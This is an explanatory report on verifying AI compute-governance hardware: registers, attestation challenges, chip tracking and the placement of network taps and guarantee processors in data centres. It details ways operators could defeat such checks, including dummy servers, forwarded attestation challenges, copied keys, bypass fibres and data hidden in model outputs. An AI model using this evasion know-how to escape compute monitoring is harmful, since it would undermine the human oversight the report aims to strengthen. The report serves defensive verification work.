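# How regulators can verify that compliance hardware is installed and switched on

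## What compliance hardware is and the five claims to check

Compliance hardware is equipment that reports or limits what a computer system does, so that someone other than the owner can check or enforce a rule. In AI governance, those systems are servers full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, usually data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Hardware attracts regulators because data and algorithms are hard to police. Anyone can copy them, whereas accelerators are physical objects and a few companies control their manufacture. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suitably equipped chips could report to a regulator how much computation a training run used, show which accelerators are wired together, confirm where a chip is, and stop working when a licence runs out.

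Suppose a law requires every large AI server to carry a compliance module, meaning any such device, whether built into the chip or attached to it. The regulator then needs to know whether the servers really have one. The operator, which is the company or state that runs the servers and physically controls them, can declare that they do and send a list of serial numbers. An inspector can then visit and compare the list with the labels.

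A recent American criminal case suggests how inspectors on such a visit could be fooled. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers full of export-controlled Nvidia chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own use, and the defendants had large numbers of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on. They allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in the servers' place. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, all of them dummies if the prosecutors are right. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, two men used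 a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another has pleaded not guilty and the third is still at large, so the account remains an allegation for those two.

A regulator checking compliance modules has a harder job than the auditors in that warehouse, who only had to establish that some servers were there. A module may be a small circuit board or a corner of a chip, and it is of little use unless it is also connected and running.

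### Three kinds of module

Some modules are features of the accelerator itself. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has several that a regulator could use, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory. A secure-boot routine checks the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the device, before running it. The chip also supports attestation, which means it can produce a signed statement of its identity and of the software and settings it is running, and this statement can be checked remotely. It also has counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power.

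All of this is in products today, but Nvidia built it for other purposes. The security features protect cloud customers who share machines, and they do little against an owner who physically tampers with the hardware. The counters are debugging tools, open to anyone with access to the firmware interface. Many processors and network chips support attestation, but not in a uniform way. Onni Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that a government cannot mandate attestation without precise standards to refer to.

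Other modules are separate devices attached to the system. A network tap, for example, copies or records the data passing along a link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully specified example, the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on every link between a cluster and the outside world and compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash. No such device exists yet, but its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

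Power sensors also belong among the attached devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops at length the idea of estimating how much computing a site did from its electricity use, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that total. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but nobody has settled which sensors are good enough for this purpose or how much power a given AI workload should draw.

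A more ambitious attached device is a second processor that supervises the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this a guarantee processor. It would sit between the accelerator and everything else, with access to all data and instructions going in or out. It could block the accelerator from operating if, for example, three months passed without a firmware update.

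The same proposal supplies the standard example of a sealed enclosure. The accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor would all sit inside a casing with sensors, and an attempt to open it would erase the private key with which the device signs its reports. As an option, the attempt would also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip. Engineers call such an enclosure tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows visible or measurable traces if someone opens or alters it, so someone has to inspect it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their scheme is feasible, though they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Baker and colleagues list suitable server enclosures among the things that someone must still design and manufacture.

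Only the built-in features are on the market in anything close to the required form. Attached devices are appealing because some could be added to the millions of accelerators already in use.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's survey of readiness is the broadest. It classifies 20 mechanisms from the governance literature: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale and gives several more than one rating because their easy and hard versions differ so much.

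| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing and usage records; recognising AI workloads at cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload recognition that withstands evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; software-based chip location; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial features; external limits on cluster networking; controls on the chipmaking supply chain |
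| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip counting of operations; attesting a whole workload; cryptographic proof of training; guarantee processors; attestation that withstands a state; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to building it | Several parties jointly unlocking a training run; networking limits inside the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

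The top row consists of records, legal powers, meters that data centres already have, and on-site inspectors, so none of it needs a new device in a server. The mechanisms that a treaty would rely on most, such as on-chip counting and hardware off-switches, are in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years before enough chips carry them, which puts wide coverage five and a half to eight years after a decision to start.

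These ratings are based on published proposals rather than device tests, and they take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A "near term" rating for attestation means that the mechanism could soon work. The regulator also needs to know whether an outsider could confirm that it is working on every machine in a building, which the rating doesn't cover.

### The five claims

As an example, we can take a data centre with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight, with one compliance module in each server. This is large but realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues already described frontier developers as training on more than 100,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100s with roughly 10 megawatts, so the example site would draw about 100 megawatts. The paper also cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, enough to fill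 about 200 such sites.

One module per server is only one possible arrangement. Petrie and colleagues allow for one guarantee processor per chip or one managing several chips in a shared enclosure, and a gateway at the edge of the network would need far fewer devices. Whatever the arrangement, even a small percentage of modules not working properly matters in a data centre this large. If 99% of the modules in the example data centre work as they should, 125 servers, with 1,000 accelerators in total, are running unsupervised.

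A covered system is a server or cluster that the rule requires to carry a module. The verifier is whoever must be convinced that the modules are installed and switched on, whether a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor. That statement consists of five claims, each of which can be false while the other four are true.

1. *Every covered system is on the register*, the verifier's list of systems with the identity and location of each. This fails if the operator registers all 12,500 servers, equips every one of them properly, and runs another 400 in a rented building that it never mentions.
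2. *Each system contains a genuine module.* In 50 of the servers, the board in the module's slot is a copy that sends out well-formed reports with invented contents. It is in the right place, it is on, its version number is the approved one, and nobody has touched it since installation.
3. *The module's placement lets it observe or control everything it should.* A genuine network tap faithfully records the traffic on its cable, while a second cable leaves the back of the rack.
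4. *The module is on, with the approved settings.* The installer left a genuine and well-placed module in a maintenance mode, and from its first day it has sent regular messages and measured nothing.
5. *Nothing has changed since the last check.* An inspector finds everything in order in March and again in September. From April to August the operator had the modules bypassed.

These claims need separate checks because evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. A valid attestation is good evidence that a chip is genuine and running approved firmware, which bears on the second and fourth claims, but it doesn't reveal an unregistered server or a cable that bypasses the tap. An inspector can trace the cables, but they could be changed after the inspector leaves. The dummy-server case is mostly a failure of the second claim at the level of whole machines, because the numbers on the stickers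 matched the paperwork but the stickers were on the wrong objects.

Doubts about the separate claims also add up. Suppose the verifier is 95% sure of each claim about a given server, assuming the earlier claims hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. To be 95% sure that all five hold, the verifier must be about 99% sure of each.

Proposals for compliance hardware tend to work on one or two of the claims and assume the rest, which is reasonable for an engineering paper but easy to miss. Cankaya and colleagues take the third claim partly on trust, because they assume that someone is physically monitoring the building to ensure that all traffic passes through their device. They also leave undeclared hardware, such as a second data centre that the operator never reported, out of their scope, so they assume the first claim entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten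 think the first claim deserves more concern than it gets. In the eight proposals for international agreements that they compared, policies for keeping known facilities within the rules got more attention than policies for finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of a verification scheme to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

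### Three opponents

If 125 modules in the example data centre fail to report one morning, the verifier should interpret this differently depending on who runs the data centre.

If a careless operator's compliance hardware isn't working, the likely cause is an ordinary fault, such as a failed firmware update or a technician forgetting to reconnect something after swapping a board. The operator has no wish to hide the problem and will probably help to find it. Its own records are usable evidence, and the verifier needs little more than regular reports, occasional visits and a deadline for repairs. The standard of proof can be low because nobody is trying to keep these faults where an inspector would miss them.

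A company that cheats for profit can forge documents, prepare a site before an announced visit and choose which servers an inspector sees, so evidence that it handles loses most of its value. But its effort is limited, because it will cheat only while cheating is profitable. Ansari expects commercial actors to rely mostly on logical attacks, such as altering firmware or disguising workloads, and considers signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot adequate against them in principle. The verifier's aim is then to make circumvention cost more than compliance. That may be harder than it sounds, because the U.S. Department of Justice values the servers diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025 at $510 million or more, and a scheme of that size could presumably pay for expensive attacks. The company is still subject to some country's law, though, so a regulator can seize machines, question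 staff and offer a lenient deal to the first person who talks.

Most of those advantages disappear when the operator is a state. It may control the police, the courts and the inspectors' visas, and it may have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. Each chip would have to be edited separately, which Ansari considers economically implausible for thousands of chips. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because it would be in every module of a production run and all of them would pass as genuine. The stakes also differ, because a regulator that misses one cheating company can catch it next year, whereas a government that has limited its own AI programme in reliance on a treaty may fall behind a rival before it discovers the deception. That government will want evidence that holds up even if the other state uses all its resources to falsify it.

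Ansari argues against making tamper-proof hardware the standard and prefers the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. Under this model, a state may be able to defeat a device, but the attack should leave traces that somebody can find later. This seems the right target, though it depends heavily on access, because inspectors can't find the traces if they can't enter the building. The target also hasn't been met yet. Baker and colleagues, who set out to design verification that would work against states bent on concealment, expect that such states could probably get around both on-chip features and attached devices until research and development has advanced substantially.

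## Knowing which systems need a module and whether a genuine one is present

Verifiers need a register of the systems that require a module before they can start any other check, because they can't inspect a server they don't know about. Someone other than the operator has to supply most of the information in the register, since an operator that writes the list alone can leave off whatever it wants to hide.

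### Following a chip from the factory

The factory is the best place to start a register because few factories make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. The paper proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, with a presumption against any transfer outside the scheme.

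The register entry would have to include more information as the chip moves from the factory to its owner. At the factory, the entry describes one chip with its own identity, such as the key that Nvidia already fuses into its accelerators. The factory must also record chips that fail testing, because otherwise a working chip could leave as a reject. Packaging allows a cross-check, because each accelerator needs a known number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' deliveries should roughly match the number of accelerators produced. At server assembly, eight accelerators and a compliance module go into one chassis, and the entry must then link ten identities, including the server's own. The sale adds an owner, and installation adds an address. Resale changes the owner and usually the address, and scrapping closes the entry.

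Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, according to the *Methodology* for chip ownership data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI chips and data centres. A chipmaker's sales records may therefore end with a company that never runs the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and a working cluster, so inactive servers in a warehouse are normal during that time. If the prosecutors are right about the dummy servers in Southeast Asia, the smugglers took advantage of this stage, because the paperwork led to a real company that had bought servers.

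Scrapping is another weak point because a chip marked "scrapped" drops out of every later check. An operator that wanted 3,200 unsupervised accelerators could report them as broken. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, which is reasonable for an estimate of the world's stock because sales have grown so fast that old chips make little difference, but a regulator has to account for them. One remedy is to keep a chip's entry open until an independent witness has seen the chip destroyed. Resale could be treated similarly, with the seller responsible until the buyer confirms that it has the same device.

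Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect chip tracking to fail at any particular size of violation, but they concede that stealing chips in transit is easier when a violator needs fewer of them.

### How many chips have known owners and locations

No public register of this kind exists. The closest thing to one is a set of estimates from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten summarise these as 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner and 15% are in identified facilities. All three figures need some correction.

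Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of the largest data centres gives their total computing power as 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. A register has to list physical chips, and these data centres probably hold fewer than 20.2 million, because many newer chips count for more than one H100.

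The 15% figure is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 found about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten appear to have paired that share with a later, larger total. On 31 March 2026, when the total was 20.2 million, Epoch's sites held 5.2 million, or 26%. By September the share was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, is 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

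The share covered by Epoch AI tripled in about a year, mostly because its small team catalogued more sites. Epoch concentrates on the biggest sites and, with some exceptions, on those that opened in 2024 or later. The 96 sites it covered in late November have 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. That is an average of about 157 megawatts each, more than the 100-megawatt example data centre. Much of the missing 54% is presumably in ordinary company data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

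I would be most careful with the 15.7 million, if only because "traced to an owner" sounds as though someone had followed the chips.

Epoch estimated how many chips each large company owns from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales, and Epoch divided that half among Microsoft, Meta and others using analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. The resulting total for Microsoft is plausible, but this method doesn't identify individual chips.

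That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknowns. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, so those chips are presumably counted under their first buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could find owners for most of the 4.5 million. About a million would remain, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Because this bound comes from subtracting known holdings from the total, an error of 5% in the total would add or remove another million, and most of Epoch's sales estimates have 90% intervals whose upper end is about twice the lower end.

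Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Complete records from these five companies would give a regulator most of its register, though the remaining 29% would probably require most of the work.

### Finding systems that nobody declared

In the example data centre, an inspector could open all 12,500 registered servers, find a genuine, working module in each, and still know nothing about the 400 unregistered servers in the rented building. A larger sample doesn't help, because every server in it comes from the register. To find unregistered servers, the verifier needs evidence from a source independent of the register.

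A regulator could look for the data centre building itself. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, but it usually starts with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Permits for diesel generators are another good source of information. These methods work well for companies that announce their projects and file their paperwork, but a company trying to hide a data centre will avoid doing either where it can.

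The 400 hidden servers hold 3,200 accelerators and would draw about 3.2 megawatts. That is probably too small for a satellite search. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and their reasoning depends mainly on cooling:

- At 10 megawatts, a site needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
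- At 1 megawatt, it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
- At 100 kilowatts, everything fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, including one of 3.2 megawatts, the same size as the hidden building in the example. This is thin evidence for a precise threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Large sites can be inconspicuous too. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of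 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively hide them.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and some factories. There are an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A hidden 100-kilowatt site would be lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The verifier also needs the electricity company to cooperate. Whistleblowers and staff interviews don't depend on the building's appearance, but a small site employs fewer people who could talk.

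Counting chips can reveal unregistered hardware even when the building that houses it is small or looks ordinary. If delivery records show that an operator received 103,200 accelerators and the register lists 100,000, then 3,200 are missing from the register. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying more on tracking chips than on detecting secret data centres. They also expect advances in distributed training to let many separate sites work as one, which would make the size of any single building less informative.

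Delivery records show how many chips an operator received, but not where they are. A national regulator can demand that the operator account for them, but a treaty body dealing with a state may get an explanation it can't check. The records also cover only chips made after tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden ones needs to be done only once, at the start of an agreement. That search would still have to cover every chip already sold.

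### Chips already in use without a module

A regulator can require owners to replace their old accelerators, add a module to them, or exempt them.

Replacement is the cleanest solution and by far the most expensive. Servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's cost model, or about $2.6 billion for the 100-megawatt example. The old chips would still work, so someone would have to destroy or guard them.

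Retrofitting is cheaper in principle. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But in April 2026 Ansari still listed guarantee processors among the mechanisms without working prototypes, so the two years should count from when somebody funds the work. Regulators would also start with less evidence that a retrofitted module is in the right place, because technicians fit it in the operator's own building and no factory record ties it to the chips around it.

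Exempting old chips causes no problems at first, but exempt chips can be combined. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of around 5,000 that might jointly carry out a large training run. If a regulator exempts some systems, it should still put them on the register, because otherwise an operator can pass off any undeclared server as an exempt one.

As a low-tech substitute for a module, inspectors can also count the existing chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, provided the inspectors get access. It tracks old chips without revealing what they compute.

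The earlier estimate that new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely, comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Ansari repeats the estimate without updating it.

Development is behind schedule. If chipmakers had started the 18 months to four years of work in January 2024, they would have finished between mid-2025 and the start of 2028. Ansari still rates on-chip metering as needing research and development, which suggests that most of that work lies ahead.

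The deployment part depends on how fast old chips' share of total computing power shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling and every new chip carried a module, chips without one would provide a third of that computing power after one year, a ninth after two and just under 4% after three. Four years looks cautious on that assumption. If the stock only doubled each year, their share would take between four and five years to fall that far. Epoch warns against inferring a stable trend from so little data.

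A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. If development takes the minimum 18 months and the stock keeps tripling each year, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents of March 2026 would grow to about 105 million before the first module shipped, enough for roughly a thousand data centres like the example. So the published estimate may be good enough for a rule that aims to cover most computing, but it is too optimistic for a treaty whose members fear a single hidden cluster, because the old chips remain a problem until they wear out or someone collects them.

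### How a module proves its identity

For a server on the register, the verifier can ask the module to identify itself. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that develops security standards, describes the basic ingredients: a key pair built into the device, a certificate from its maker, and signed claims that a verifier compares with its policy. With a random challenge added, the exchange goes like this:

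1. At manufacture, the module receives a private key, which should never leave it, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Only the private key can produce signatures that the public key will confirm.
2. The maker issues a certificate containing the public key and the module's serial number, and signs it with the maker's own key.
3. When the verifier wants to check the module, it sends a long random number that it has never used before. This is the challenge.
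4. The module signs the challenge together with a statement of its identity, and returns the signature and the certificate. The statement can also include its settings, which matter for whether the module is really on.
5. The verifier uses the maker's public key to check the certificate, then uses the module's public key to check that the signature covers the challenge it has just sent.
6. It looks up the public key and serial number in the register and confirms that they belong to the server it meant to ask.

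If the private key is *s*, the public key *p*, the challenge *r* and the statement *m*, the module returns the signature σ = Sign(*s*, *r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "joined to". The verifier accepts if Verify(*p*, *r* ‖ *m*, σ) succeeds, the certificate for *p* is valid and *p* appears in the right register entry.

The challenge stops an operator from recording a module's reply, unplugging the module, and playing the recording back at a later check. A challenge of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an operator could not realistically record enough replies to have the right one.

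A successful exchange proves that a device holding that private key replied after the verifier sent the challenge, but not that the device is in the server being checked. Networks forward messages, so a module can answer from another room or country. If the operator took all 12,500 attached modules out of their servers and plugged them in together in a storeroom, every one could still give a valid reply.

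The dummy servers didn't work, so they couldn't have signed a challenge, and moving stickers around with a hair dryer wouldn't have changed that. But if the genuine servers were running abroad, someone could in principle have forwarded the challenges to them and returned the answers.

The exchange also does not prove that only one device holds the key. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts the key can send false reports. A remote verifier cannot tell a copied key from the original. It might notice if the same key was used from two addresses on the same day, but not if the copy had replaced the original.

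How much a match with the register proves also depends on who supplied the register. The Trusted Computing Group explains that a cloud company can check whether a device came from an approved vendor, moved through the supply chain as expected and reached the right data centre. The company's customers see only part of this evidence and rely on the company to tell them correctly which machine should be doing their work. A customer may accept that reliance, but a regulator investigating the company can't, which is why the factory and delivery records matter so much. Some cloud companies now also make their own chips, so the company that signs the certificate may be the one under inspection. These checks don't establish whether the approved design itself should be trusted.

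### Connecting the identity to a particular server

What a regulator can learn from a reply depends partly on where the key is. If the module is part of the accelerator chip, a valid reply at least suggests that a real accelerator is powered on somewhere. A reply from a separate board provides no information about accelerators. To provide some, the board could send its own challenges to the eight accelerators in its server and include their serial numbers in its signed report. If the operator then moved the board to a storeroom, the report would no longer contain the expected serial numbers, unless the operator also moved the accelerators or forwarded their replies.

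The simplest on-site check is to compare serial-number labels with the register. This finds missing and unexpected servers, but labels can end up on the wrong machines. The check is stronger if the inspector also obtains the serial number electronically, in a signed reply, and confirms that the label, reply and register entry agree.

The inspector can mostly solve the forwarding problem by disconnecting the server from the operator's network, attaching trusted equipment directly to the module and sending the challenge through it. A valid reply must then come from inside the machine or through a hidden connection that the inspector has missed. Opening the case makes such a connection easier to find and shows whether the board looks like the approved design. Doing this 12,500 times would be laborious, so the verifier would normally choose a sample.

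A counterfeit board with a copied key could still pass. Physically unclonable functions make such a board harder to produce, because these circuits turn tiny accidental differences between chips into a digital fingerprint. In one common type, the cells of a small memory settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on microscopic variations from manufacturing. Another chip of the same design will match only about half the bits. The same chip will repeat nearly all of its pattern each time, and error correction removes the remaining differences. The maker doesn't choose the pattern and has no practical way to build a second chip with the same one.

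A module can use this fingerprint to recreate its private key each time it starts, so the key isn't stored while the power is off. Alternatively, if the circuit gives different responses to different inputs, the maker can record a table of inputs and responses at the factory. An inspector can later try a few of the inputs and check the device's responses against the table.

Neither method protects completely. The recreated key has to exist inside the chip while the module is using it, and an attacker who extracts it then can use it like any other stolen key, because "unclonable" describes only the circuit that produces it. The table of responses has to stay secret, and for some designs an attacker who collects enough responses can train a model to predict the rest. Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the chip, so the inspector still has to establish which server it is in.

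### Reconciling the records with the building

Suppose the operator of the example data centre agrees to move nothing while the verifier challenges every module and counts every server. The register has 12,500 entries, 12,455 modules give distinct valid replies, and inspectors count 12,498 servers.

At first sight only two servers are missing and 45 modules are silent. Matching the lists line by line, with invented but consistent numbers, gives a less comfortable result:

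| On the register? | Valid reply? | Server found? | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 12,430 | The records agree |
| Yes | Yes | No | 15 | The server or module has moved, or someone has copied the key |
| Yes | No | Yes | 48 | The module is faulty, off, missing or counterfeit |
| Yes | No | No | 7 | The server has left without a record, through sale, scrapping or theft |
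| No | Yes | Yes | 6 | A new server hasn't reached the register |
| No | No | Yes | 14 | An undeclared server has no working module |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | A genuine module is running in an unknown place |

Of the registered servers, 22 are missing, but the total is only two short because 20 unregistered servers are present. Similarly, 55 registered modules did not reply, but 10 replies from unregistered modules reduce the apparent shortfall to 45. A verifier that compared only the totals would miss most of these discrepancies.

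The 48 silent modules are the largest group and may be the least alarming. The Trusted Computing Group points out that some machines will fail in any large deployment, and that one wrong attestation result can cause hardware worth millions to be condemned. Giving a cooperative operator a repair deadline is a sensible first response. An inspector should still open some of these servers, because a remote check can't distinguish a counterfeit module that can't sign from a genuine one that is broken.

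The 15 valid replies without a server are harder to explain as faults, since a broken board wouldn't reply from another location. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as moving the servers to another site before updating the records. But until it can show where the servers went, the verifier has lost track of 120 accelerators. The verifier can ask the manufacturer to identify who bought the four unregistered modules without a server.

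Even the 12,430 complete matches establish only identity and presence, and they could include a convincing counterfeit with a copied key. The 400 servers in the rented building don't appear in any row because they aren't on the register, they send no replies, and the inspectors counted a different building. The server manufacturer's delivery records could reveal them by showing about 400 more servers than the other lists account for.

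## Confirming that the module is correctly placed

In the example data centre, 12,430 servers passed every identity and presence check, but their modules could all still be useless if installed in the wrong places.

Placement is where a module sits relative to the chips, cables or power lines that it should observe or control. A module is correctly placed if nothing it should cover can bypass it. A network tap at the edge of a cluster must be on every link to systems outside the cluster. A power sensor must measure every supply to the machines it covers, and a processor that supervises an accelerator must be on every path into and out of the chip.

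Most of the difficulty is in confirming that every cable has a tap. An inspector can see the tap on a given cable, but must also rule out cables that nobody has mentioned.

A meter can easily miss some of the power going to the hardware, even when no one is trying to cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 could reveal hidden training, using a probe clamped to the card's auxiliary power supply. The probe missed the current that the card draws through the slot connecting it to the server. Such a slot can supply up to 75 watts, about an eighth of what the card uses at full load, but the gap didn't invalidate the experiment. A meter on a whole server can miss much more, because servers often have two separate power feeds in case one fails. Metering only one feed would make a busy server look half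 idle.

### Guarding the exits from the building

Placement can matter a great deal for a device such as the Secure Gateway Device, designed by Cankaya and colleagues. Data usually arrives at a large data centre encrypted, through a router at the edge of the building's network. A gateway behind the router decrypts the data and passes it to the internal network, which distributes it to the servers. The device would sit between the gateway and the internal network, where it can read the decrypted data, although the design allows other positions between the router and the servers. Results leave by the same route in reverse.

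The device first overwrites some header fields in each network packet, such as port numbers, with random numbers, because their values are fairly arbitrary and the operator could use them to hide messages. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry little information. It then hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A separate secure facility would later re-run the declared computation and check that the output gives the same hash.

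Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The hashes travel to the verifier along a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter, which has no processor, diverts part of the light into a second fibre so that the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The operator also controls the timing of the hashes, to prevent the verifier's processor from leaking secrets by varying the gaps between them. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes on the way. The device produces the random numbers by combining a value from each side, and both sides commit to their values before either reveals one.

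These precautions apply only to cables that pass through the device. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring rules out any that bypass it, but they say they don't address how to do this monitoring.

The designers' own estimates show how much depends on the assumption that no cable bypasses the device. They expect the largest remaining leak, and the main target for further work, to be the AI model's answers, because an operator could hide information in small variations in the text. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. But one ordinary 100-gigabit fibre that bypasses the device would have 2,500 times the capacity and could carry the same model in 80 seconds.

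The extra fibre might not be conspicuous either, because it would be one more cable of the same kind as the others. The paper estimates, again with pessimistic assumptions, that 100,000 GPUs answering queries would send out about 40 gigabytes per second. Four 100-gigabit fibres could carry that, though a real site would have spares. Data can also leave without a fibre, and the paper mentions radio emissions, signals on power lines and even heat. A technician could carry out a terabyte on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum.

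The design treats correct placement as a precondition, so a regulator has to check it at installation. Even a perfectly placed gateway at the edge only makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building. It doesn't directly reveal the work, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps inside the cluster.

### Guarding the chip

The alternative is to put the module so close to the accelerator that there is little room for a bypass. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), propose an "interlock" that places the guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. An accelerator can do nothing useful without data, so to bypass the processor the operator would have to rewire the chip's own connections, which is much harder than running a spare cable across a room.

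The interlock could be a block of circuitry on the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate component that relays its network traffic. The closer it is to the chip's core, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 gigabytes per second over the PCIe connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the H100's own capacity for memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe.

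A replacement network card is the version of the module that engineers could most easily add to existing machines. It is well placed to observe large training runs, because data travelling between servers normally passes through network cards. But the eight accelerators in a server can also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so they could work together unrecorded. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which connects accelerators in the same way, 72 of them could do this.

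Spare connectors are another problem. Petrie and Aarne note that the trays in an NVL72 have eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be empty, and suggest that a guarantee processor could use one. An operator could in principle use another for an unapproved network card. A module in a spare slot is also off the main data path, so it is easier to feed it false readings. They add that attackers could separate a retrofitted module from its accelerator more easily than an integrated one, and propose sealing the module and accelerator in a single enclosure.

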